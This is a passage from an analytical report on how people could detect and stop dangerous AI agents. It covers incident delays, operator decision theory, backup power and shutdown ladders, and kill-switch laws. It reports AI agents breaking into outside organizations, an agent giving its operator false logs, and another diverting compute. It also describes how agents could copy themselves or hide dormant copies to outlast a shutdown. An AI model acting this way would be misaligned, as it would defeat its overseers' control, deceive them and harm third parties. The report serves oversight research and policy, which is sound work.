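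In an earlier OpenAI case, staff apparently recognized the problem, but the public did not hear about it at the time. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story. Hugging Face might have looked at OpenAI sooner if it had known about the wiki.

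The table shows the delays in these cases, as far as the dates allow:

| Case | What the agents did | When people recognized it or acted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | Left the first note on May 12 | An internal team saw the board around May 26 | About two weeks |
| OpenAI's package server | Became administrators on June 26 | Responders found out on July 5 | Nine days |
| Break-in, as seen by OpenAI | Obtained internal data on July 11 | OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Nine days |
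| Break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | Obtained internal data on July 11 | Hugging Face had cut off access by July 13 | At most two and a half days |
| OpenAI's own systems | Set off an alert at 12:03 on July 19 | Responders began stopping runs at 17:37 | Five and a half hours after the alert |
| Anthropic's tests | Breached three organizations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 | At most about four months |
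| German wiki | Hijacked the site earlier in 2026 | Employees knew for weeks before OpenAI confirmed it | Unknown |

The shortest delay in the table is five and a half hours, counting only the time from the alert to the first attempt to stop the agents. During that time, the agents took control of an important machine. Knight Capital's program did its damage in 45 minutes, so even the fastest of these responses could be too slow for a system that does harm that quickly.

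### How much weight can these cases bear?

There are few cases, and most involve one company over three months. In most of them, something also went wrong. A company has little reason to publish a report when a responder stops an agent within a minute and no harm results, so the delays in the table are probably longer than typical ones.

The record of OpenAI's decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not check it, because OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the logs they saw date from July 7 or later. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were also outside their scope. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting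 investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

Knowing about the break-in also makes the decision of June 27 look worse than it may have looked at the time. The on-call staff probably saw the alert as one of many, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Letting the run continue was careless if there was one a year, but if there were ten a day, the staff may have been following a rule that had worked well until then.

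OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. In later experiments, it found that agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. Responders may therefore need to stop agents far less often in ordinary use. The experiments provide little evidence about whether responders would recognize when to stop one, which might be harder if such cases were rare.

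None of these accounts describes what data center staff saw during the incidents, so the comparison with those staff is an inference. The machines were busy because OpenAI had scheduled the tests, and the most important evidence was in the agents' text and the server's list of users, which technicians would not have had access to. The July 4 outage is the one event they might have noticed, and even the responders understood it only after looking inside the software.

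## How certain should a person be before stopping an AI system?

OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on June 27, investigated it and let the ExploitGym run continue, which turned out to be a mistake. But staff who stopped a run after every alert would probably make far more mistakes, because they would interrupt a lot of harmless work. How certain they need to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An alert may not make them that certain if the danger is rare or the alerts are unreliable.

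### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists analyze decisions like this with signal detection theory. A person has to judge from imperfect evidence whether a signal is present, which here means a dangerous AI system. Her decision can turn out in four ways:

| | The system is dangerous | The system is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She stops it | Hit | False alarm |
| She lets it run | Miss | Correct rejection |

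An operator's hit rate is the share of dangerous systems she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones she stops. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell dangerous systems from harmless ones. Her threshold is how much evidence of danger she requires before she stops a system.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on sustained attention, describe how the psychologist Donald Broadbent distinguished stricter observers from more discerning ones at a symposium in 1961. Another participant had reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones after practice, and supposed that they had become stricter. Broadbent replied that stricter observers would report fewer signals, both real and imaginary, so these observers must have become better at telling the two apart.

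The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An alarm that sounds for 90 percent of dangerous systems and 1 percent of harmless ones has a d′ of about 3.6. If its designers raise the threshold until only 0.1 percent of harmless systems set it off, it will catch only about 70 percent of the dangerous ones. To get fewer false alarms without more misses, they need better evidence.

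A d′ of zero means a person is as likely to stop a harmless system as a dangerous one. A technician who sees only power, heat and hardware faults is roughly in this position if she has to tell agents breaking into a network from a program that drafts letters. If she requires less certainty before stopping a system, she will stop more of both kinds.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who check an AI system's outputs for errors. They give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may change the overseer's sensitivity or her readiness to report an error. What counts as an inaccurate output is fairly clear. But Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can look for unfair outputs, because without one nobody can tell a hit from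 a false alarm. The same difficulty applies to dangerous behavior by an agent. OpenAI's staff would have had an easier decision on June 27 if they had had a written standard for how far a hacking test may spread.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Suppose a person thinks the system is dangerous with probability p. F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right choice. If she stops the system, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p)F. If she lets it run, her expected cost is pM. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

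pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, and 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. So she can be right to stop a system she believes is almost certainly harmless.

The formula assumes that stopping works. If cutting the power would prevent only a tenth of the harm, M should include only that tenth. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Waiting is sensible when harm builds up slowly, but Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault.

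The numbers in the following example are invented. An AI system becomes dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 shifts. An alarm sounds in 90 percent of the dangerous shifts and 1 percent of the harmless ones, and there is a second, independent alarm of the same quality. A million shifts would turn out like this:

| | Dangerous shifts | Harmless shifts | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
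| The first alarm sounds | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both alarms sound | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The alarm sounds during 90 percent of dangerous shifts and only 1 percent of harmless ones. Even so, when it sounds, the system is more than 99 percent likely to be harmless, because harmless shifts are so common that false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones.

Now suppose that a false alarm costs $5 million in lost work and a miss costs $100 million. The break-even probability is then about 4.8 percent, so the person on shift should let the system run after one alarm and stop it after two. If a miss costs $10 billion instead, the break-even probability falls to 0.05 percent, and the person should stop the system after one alarm. Over the million shifts, stopping at every first alarm would cost about $50 billion in needless outages. It would prevent $9 billion of harm if a miss costs $100 million, and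 $900 billion if a miss costs $10 billion.

If a person's readings carry no information about the danger, her estimate of its probability stays at 0.01 percent whatever her screen shows. This is below both break-even probabilities, so she never has grounds to stop the system. If a miss cost more than about $50 billion, she would have grounds to stop it on every shift. But then nobody should run the system, and people could work that out without her readings.

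F also depends on how much she stops. Pausing a single agent might cost $50,000 instead of $5 million. With M at $100 million, the break-even probability for the pause is 0.05 percent, so one alarm justifies pausing the agent but not cutting power to the hall. This is a good reason for OpenAI's rule that responders pause an agent unless they can show that the alert is false. The same reasoning suggests that the staff on June 27 needed only weak evidence, since repeating a test costs little.

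### When two alarms have the same cause

Two alarms raise the probability to 45 percent only if they are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely, and the same is true of correct alarms. If both alarms use the same sensor and the second just repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.9 percent.

Most real pairs of alarms are probably somewhere in between. Suppose ordinary backups often set off both alarms, so that the second goes off in half the cases where the first is false. If the second still catches 90 percent of the dangerous cases, the two alarms together raise the probability of danger to only about 1.6 percent. When a miss costs $100 million, they would justify a stop only if the second alarm stayed silent in at least 84 percent of the cases where the first was false.

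A technician's readings are far from independent. Rack power, chip temperature and coolant heat all follow the energy a job uses, so a rise in all three is roughly one piece of evidence. The airspeed probes on Air France 447 had the same weakness, because the same conditions could ice up more than one of them. An alert about an agent's reasoning text and an alert about its network traffic would confirm each other better, because harmless events are less likely to cause both.

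The silence of a working alarm is also evidence. If the first alarm stays silent, the probability of danger drops from 0.01 percent to about 0.001 percent. FirstEnergy's operators could learn nothing from their alarms' silence because the alarms had frozen.

### How people respond to rare dangers

Researchers have tested how well people find rare things by showing them a series of images and asking whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among many L shapes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people do much worse when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did.

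Experts also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed mammographers images of the same cancers in two settings. The mammographers missed 30 percent in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent in a set of images where it was common.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied much rarer targets with data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. Players found only 27 percent of the items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. These figures come from *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. The players had nothing at stake, but the game provided about 200 million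 trials, and a laboratory could hardly run enough trials to study items this rare.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

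This shift is partly rational, because the rarer a danger is, the more evidence it takes to reach any given probability that it is present. It becomes a mistake when missing the danger would do so much harm that a person should act on weak evidence anyway. People seem to adjust more for rarity than for harm. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, volunteers got better at finding rare targets when these earned a larger reward than common ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

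Experience can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. After a long run of harmless alerts, a responder could likewise learn to expect nothing wrong. Someone who worked 220 shifts a year with the invented alarm would hear it about twice a year and wait about 50 years on average for a true one.

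Other researchers put more weight on attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, telling a responder to be less strict would not help much.

Attention also declines during a shift. In studies that Norman Mackworth began publishing in 1948, people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether people become less sensitive to signals, require stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking from time to time. These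 explanations are hard to tell apart because someone who looks away reports fewer real signals and raises fewer false alarms, as does someone who requires stronger evidence.

FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that people in a simulation of video surveillance with several cameras missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours. A technician watching a screen for an odd pattern would face a similar task. She would do better with an alarm that stays lit until she responds, because people in vigilance experiments have to catch signals that disappear quickly.

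But people also tend to rely too much on automatic systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of automation complacency, in which people do not check an automatic system enough, and of automation bias, in which they overlook problems that an imperfect aid does not flag or follow its wrong advice. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

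These findings are discouraging for a technician whose main job is to repair equipment. They are also a reason to expect less from training, the only factor that Sterz and colleagues listed as helping with all four conditions for effective oversight.

Regular tests may work better than ordinary training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a target that appeared in 10 percent of images. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 images and told them after each one whether it had contained a target. Some students saw added images that all contained targets and were scattered among the others. The rest saw the added images in a separate block, where half contained targets. Both versions helped about equally, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports do something similar when they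 project pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the ones in the tests. An AI developer could mix staged incidents with real alerts, but this would mainly prepare staff for kinds of misbehavior the developer had already thought of.

### Who pays for each mistake?

F and M are supposed to include the consequences for everyone, but a technician at a breaker faces different consequences herself. If she shuts down a hall unnecessarily, her employer will probably know by the end of the shift that she caused the outage, and may blame her. If she leaves a dangerous system running, the harm falls on other people, and nobody expected her to recognize the danger.

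Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a needless outage would cost her $50,000 in lost pay and prospects, while a miss would cost her $5,000. Her break-even probability is then 91 percent, even if the right figure for society is 0.05 percent. She would still be better off leaving the machines on after two independent alarms, when the system is 45 percent likely to be dangerous, and better instruments would not change these incentives.

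Her employer's costs can also differ from society's. An AI developer pays the full cost of halting its test, but an outside company such as Hugging Face bears much of the harm if agents break into its servers. If the developer expected to pay only 1 percent of a $10 billion harm, its break-even probability would rise from 0.05 percent to 4.8 percent, and it would ignore a single alarm that should have led it to stop.

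People may not stop in time even when they share the harm. Pilots who land from an unstable approach risk their own lives, and Knight Capital was losing its own money. A technician has neither of these reasons to act.

### What if nobody can estimate the costs?

A company can estimate F for a data center from past outages and customer complaints. But nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate M or the probability that a system becomes dangerous during a shift. People could therefore get almost any answer they wanted by adjusting M. Anyone who accepts Soares and Yudkowsky's claim that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone would set M so high that such a system should never run.

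For less extreme harms, a rough estimate can be enough, because the break-even probability depends only on the ratio of M to F. In the invented example, one alarm justifies a stop if a miss costs at least 111 times as much as a false alarm. With F at $5 million, people who disagree about whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion should agree to stop the system after one alarm.

Uncertainty about how often the system becomes dangerous is a more serious problem. If it became dangerous once in 100,000 shifts instead of once in 10,000, one alarm would justify a stop only if a miss were about 1,100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

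People who refuse to estimate how bad a miss or a false alarm would be still make decisions that depend on it. In the example, someone who lets the system run after one alarm is acting as if a miss were less than 111 times as bad as a false alarm, even if she has never thought about it. If the company sets the threshold beforehand and writes down its reasons, engineers, customers and regulators can challenge the number, which they can't do when the threshold is an unstated judgment by whoever was on call.

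The developer could calculate the probabilities in advance, as reactor engineers did when they chose the 2,385 psi limit, so that staff on shift would not have to. The developer could then give staff a stop criterion, such as two alerts from independent sources.

After a few hundred alerts, the company would know roughly what share were false alarms. It would learn much less about misses, because real dangers are rare and it may not hear about the ones it overlooks. Its record would therefore tend to make the rule look too cautious, with about 111 false alarms for every true one in the invented example. If the company adjusted its threshold only to reduce false alarms, it could end up raising it so far that the alarm missed most real dangers.

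## If staff cut the power, would the AI system stop?

Even if staff have good reason to stop an AI system, cutting the power may not stop it. Engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails, and cloud software to keep running when a data center fails.

### What happens when the power goes off

Suppose power staff disconnect a typical data center from the grid. The servers keep running:

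1. Batteries take over at once. They usually last several minutes.
2. Diesel generators start automatically and take over from the batteries, often within a minute.
3. The generators run until their fuel is gone. Many sites store enough for a day or two, and trucks can bring more.

Facility staff can do more, because they can cut the power between the batteries and the servers. A technician can open a rack's breakers, although many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so she has to open both. Some halls also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires and electric shocks, that disconnects all the computers in the room from the batteries as well as the grid. After that:

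1. The servers use up the energy stored in their power supplies within a few hundredths of a second and stop.
2. Anything that existed only in their memory disappears. Saved files, including a model's weights, stay on the drives.
3. If the developer serves the model from several sites, software notices that these servers no longer answer and sends users' requests to the others, often within seconds.
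4. A training run on these servers halts. It can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its progress, when the power returns or on other machines that can reach the copy.

A company might serve a model from four equal sites, each running at 70 percent of capacity. If a technician shuts one down, the other three can absorb its work by running at about 93 percent. An agent that was using the closed site might get an error, try again and continue.

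Work can also move when somebody tampers with the hardware. Google explains in a description last updated in May 2024 that its machines report physical events, such as an opened enclosure or an inserted device, and that its systems pick out the few combinations that indicate a high risk. One example is an alarm from a secure rack's door together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case. Programs on the affected machines can then end sensitive services and wipe sensitive data, and the network can isolate the rack. Depending on the situation, Google can also restart the work on other machines or in other data centers.

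Google describes this as a response to tampering, and its examples don't include an ordinary power cut. It is meant to protect data from an attacker who already has access to the building. But a technician who forced open a rack to pull out a server could set off the same alarms, and the agents she was trying to stop might then resume in another building.

### Data centers that lost the grid and kept running

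In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Grid operators have detailed records of data centers switching to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) lists three large cases since 2024 on the grid that PJM operates across 13 US states and Washington, D.C. The largest began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, with a fault on a high-voltage line in the area served by Dominion, a Virginia utility. About 3,800 megawatts of load switched to backup power. Dominion said that it had not disconnected the data centers and that their own control systems had made the switch (The Energy News Beat, *Data Center Alley Crisis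 Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*).

PJM reported that losing the first data centers raised the voltage on the grid, and that another 1,099 megawatts of data centers then disconnected. Total demand on PJM's grid dropped from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM told power plants to produce less and was back within its operating limits in nine minutes.

Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, explains how such a switch can happen. The controls count disturbances in the power supply, and after three within a minute, they keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it. NERC's *Incident Review* of a similar event in July 2024 found that data centers had moved their loads to backup in response to a disturbance. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, and the American Public Power Association reports that NERC found the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it.

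In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

Some new sites may not depend on the grid even in normal operation. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centers would need other sources for up to 58 percent of their power if they kept growing at the current rate without drawing more from the grid. Stopping a site that runs on its own turbines would require shutting down the turbines or their gas supply, which a grid operator doesn't control.

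### Four things that "stop" can mean

People who talk about switching off an AI system may mean a single server or every copy of a model in the world. These require different actions by different people:

| What has to stop | What it takes | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | A technician cuts all its power feeds | The same job on other machines |
| One building | Facility staff cut off the batteries and generators as well as the grid | The same model at other sites |
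| One model everywhere | The developer and the cloud companies that host the model end its jobs at every site | Copies that someone else holds |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Investigators find each copy, and whoever controls the hardware stops it | Any copy that nobody has found |

An agent can also be spread over several places. Its model may run on GPUs in one building, while the program that sends instructions to the model and carries out the model's commands runs in another. If a technician shuts down the GPUs, that program could send its next request to another site or to a different company's model. If she shuts down the other building, the model keeps running but this agent can no longer act, unless a copy of the program exists elsewhere.

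### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder, with cutting the grid connection last because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Rung | Who would do it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
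| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
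| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | Officials must reach many private companies and cannot miss a single route, and their legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

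Facility staff are on the fourth rung and power staff are on the sixth. The fourth rung is more useful because people inside the building can also cut off the generators. But if the company that runs the building refuses to act, power staff cannot easily make up for that refusal from outside.

Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the upper rungs can fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people responsible. Just as two alarms on one sensor are little better than one, six ways of stopping a system therefore provide less protection than they seem to.

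Their white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the agent may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, and people may be uncertain about the law and about which institutions would act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) reports that a court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself.

The analysis covers only US authority over facilities that serve US frontier models, and it assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move before people detect it and order a shutdown. They add that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device.

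An AI system could keep running after staff cut the power if it had already been copied elsewhere, though this is more plausible for an agent's program than for a large model. A fast link can carry a one-terabyte model out of a building in minutes, so waiting a day for a court order would leave plenty of time to copy it. Running the copy is harder. The model needs about a terabyte of fast memory, nearly all the memory of a server with eight H200 GPUs, and someone has to pay for that server or fail to notice who is using it. An agent's program can be small and send requests to a model running elsewhere, so it needs only an ordinary computer.

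### When a local stop would work

Cutting the power is most likely to stop a training run at a single site. Large runs need thousands of GPUs in constant contact, and few other sites could take one over at short notice. The developer could later restart the run from a checkpoint, but someone would have to decide to do so unless the developer's software restarts runs automatically. If the run is spread over several sites, losing one would usually interrupt it too, though a developer can prepare the others to continue without it.

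Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. Disconnecting these smaller sites from the grid is also less precise, because a small data center may share a power line with its neighbors, while a huge training site often has its own substation.

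A local stop can still work on a finished model if people know which hardware it uses. In Fortune's account, Summer Yue stopped her email agent when she gave up on instructions and pulled the plug. Colgan and colleagues describe a larger, hypothetical case. A mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a colocation data center, where several companies rent space for their machines. Over several weeks, its agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The model's developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. The company running the agent sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

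In that situation, a technician who can cut the power might be more useful than the developer. If the agent is confined to the company's racks, she can stop it in minutes and leave the other tenants' machines on. But she would be even less likely to recognize the danger than the company whose logs the agent falsified. A victim or an investigator who had traced the attack to the building would probably have to warn her.

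### What a shutdown would harm

Most data halls also run systems other than the one somebody wants to stop. If a hospital's patient records are on the same circuit, cutting the power may force hospital staff to switch to paper mid-shift. The Indian Express (2026) warns that an abrupt shutdown of AI systems could disrupt daily life and make cyberattacks easier. Attacks could become easier if, for example, the same machines ran other companies' intrusion-detection software.

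Cutting power to a whole area instead of one building would affect people with no connection to computing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the loss of life-support equipment among the possible consequences of losing power infrastructure. Hospitals have generators, but many people who use a ventilator at home do not.

Even if a power cut at one large site went smoothly, it could disturb the grid. When the first data centers disconnected in July 2026, the voltage rose enough to make others disconnect too. Power staff who planned a disconnection could first warn the grid operator and ask power plants to reduce their output, which nobody could do that morning. But this takes time, which they might not have in an emergency.

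A shutdown can also destroy evidence. A server's memory may hold the agent's latest instructions, the keys to its encrypted files and a list of its open connections, and cutting the power erases all of it. People who investigate computer break-ins therefore often disconnect a machine from the network and copy its memory before they switch it off.

A technician can unplug network cables as well as open breakers. If she removes every connection, the agent can no longer reach other companies. The machine stays on, which preserves its memory for investigators but also lets the agent delete files on it. If an agent is attacking an outside company, unplugging the cables will often be the better first step, provided that someone can tell her which ones to unplug and the machine has no other connection.

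### Is a dark building a safe state?

An agent can leave work for people to do after its machines lose power, just as a reactor's core still needs cooling after the chain reaction stops. The agent may have stolen passwords that still work, installed programs on other companies' computers, or given tasks to other agents.

Suppose someone had cut the power to every machine running OpenAI's agents on the evening of July 11, during the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents would have stopped sending new commands, which would have prevented a great deal of harm. But they had already begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers and shared its credentials on their message board. Hugging Face would still have had to check its machines for anything the agents had left behind and replace the credentials they had taken.

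Agents don't need great skill to get into other people's systems. According to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu, Anthropic's models got into three companies through internet access that an outside vendor had given them by mistake. As in the Hugging Face case, the models ran in one place and did harm in another.

According to Axios, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs, which could keep them from being used after the agent is halted. Cutting the power at a breaker cannot do that. But the switch can block only credentials that somebody knows about, and an agent that has created its own accounts may have others.

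In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill to test whether a stop has worked. An authorized employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including one that waits in a queue, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks that the queued changes stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent delegated have ended, and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky does not accept a green dashboard light as proof. Such a light could mislead staff much as the valve light at Three Mile Island did.

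Hidden copies would be even harder to deal with. Gruetzemacher warns that a system people seem to have contained may have left dormant copies on other devices. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington whose players shut down a rogue AI internationally and unplugged all the servers. They took a few months to do this thoroughly, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that the AI would outmaneuver them. The exercise shows what its participants believed, but it isn't evidence that a real system could survive this way.

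Vermeer of the research organization RAND made a preliminary assessment of three options for combating a rogue AI that had spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialized AI tools to fight it. Facility staff have no part in the first two, which would also cause enormous collateral damage.

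### Knowing where the system runs

To stop a dangerous AI system by cutting the power, a technician has to know both that the system is dangerous and that it is running on her circuit. The second can be just as hard to find out. In March 2026, Fortune reported that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, so a list of the machines assigned to an agent may not include every machine it uses.

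Staff can use the break-even probability from the previous section to work out how precisely they need to locate an agent. Suppose they are certain that a dangerous agent is running in one of 40 similar halls, but they don't know which. As before, a needless outage costs $5 million and a miss costs $100 million, so the break-even probability is about 4.8 percent. The chance that the agent is in any particular hall is only 2.5 percent, which is too low to justify shutting that hall down. Shutting down all 40 would stop the agent, but the 39 needless outages would cost $195 million, nearly twice the harm they were meant to prevent.

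If somebody can narrow the search to ten halls, the chance that any one of them holds the agent rises to 10 percent. Shutting down all ten would then be worth it, even though nine of the outages would be needless and cost $45 million. With these numbers, staff should shut down every hall on the list only if the list has fewer than 21 halls. This assumes that the agent stays where it is and has no copies elsewhere.

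Platform engineers are usually best placed to shorten the list, because they can look up which machines are running a customer's jobs. They would have to keep checking during the shutdown, since the cloud company's software might move the agent to another machine while the technician was walking to the hall.

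## Who has the authority to order or carry out a stop?

Once a platform engineer has found the hall where an agent is running, the technician still needs to know whether she may cut the power there. Her employer could let her open the breaker on her own judgment, or only when someone with the right authority orders it. It could also let her refuse to close the breaker when her manager wants the power back on, for example if nobody has checked whether the agent's stolen passwords still work.

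The authority to refuse a restart gets little attention, but it might have changed what happened at OpenAI, which resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering the server takeover. If resuming the tests had required the consent of someone outside the team running them, that person could have objected.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Lawmakers have mostly worked on who may order a stop. Colgan and colleagues observed that US bills address who decides more than how to carry out the stop.

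| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | On what grounds | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | In force, but these duties apply only from December 2027 | The organization using the system, through people it assigns to oversee it | The system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The same organization |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Conditions the developer has written down beforehand | The developer; operators of large computing clusters must also be able to |
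| US AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed kind of incident has occurred | The company that offers the system |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked from a fast-track vote in the Senate; a House bill has the same name | The developer | The system has become uncontrollable | The developer |
| US FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The developer |
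| UK amendment on data centers | Rejected by the government | The Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to expect large-scale disruption or deaths | Data center operators |

None of these would let facility staff stop a customer's AI system on their own judgment or refuse to restart one.

### Does the EU AI Act reach people who only host a system?

The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

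Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use such a system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Together, these articles come close to the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, since they require knowledge as well as a working switch.

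A company that only hosts someone else's AI system did not develop the system and does not use it under its own authority, so it is neither a provider nor a deployer. Article 26 therefore does not require it to train its technicians or to give them authority over customers' AI.

Technicians may have the authority to stop an AI system that helps to run the building. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, and its introductory text gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centers. A data center that used such a system would be its deployer and might well choose its technicians as overseers. They would then have the training and authority to stop the AI that controls the fire alarms, but no authority over the models running on the servers.

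Most large language models are general-purpose models, which come under separate rules. The European Commission can require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. National authorities can order the withdrawal of high-risk systems, but Mondaq notes that it is unclear how this would work if the AI ran outside the EU and caused harm inside it.

### California's shutdown duty for computing clusters

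SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, came closer than the EU's rules to the people who run the machines. It covered operators of computing clusters with at least 10²⁰ operations per second of capacity, which means tens of thousands of data center GPUs. When a customer rented enough of this capacity to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to do several things:

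1. Find out who the customer was and what the computing power was for.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.
3. Keep records of the customer's access.
4. Be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

The operator would therefore have had a switch and at least a little information about the workload, but the bill did not specify when the operator had to use the switch. It required more of developers, who would have had to write a detailed description, before training began, of the conditions under which they would shut everything down. Each developer could have chosen its own conditions.

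Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He later returned to the idea of a kill switch. The Indian Express reports that his executive order of September 18, 2026 set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and directed it to consider a kill switch for advanced systems. The order commissions advice, so it does not by itself authorize anyone to stop an AI system.

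### The bills in Congress

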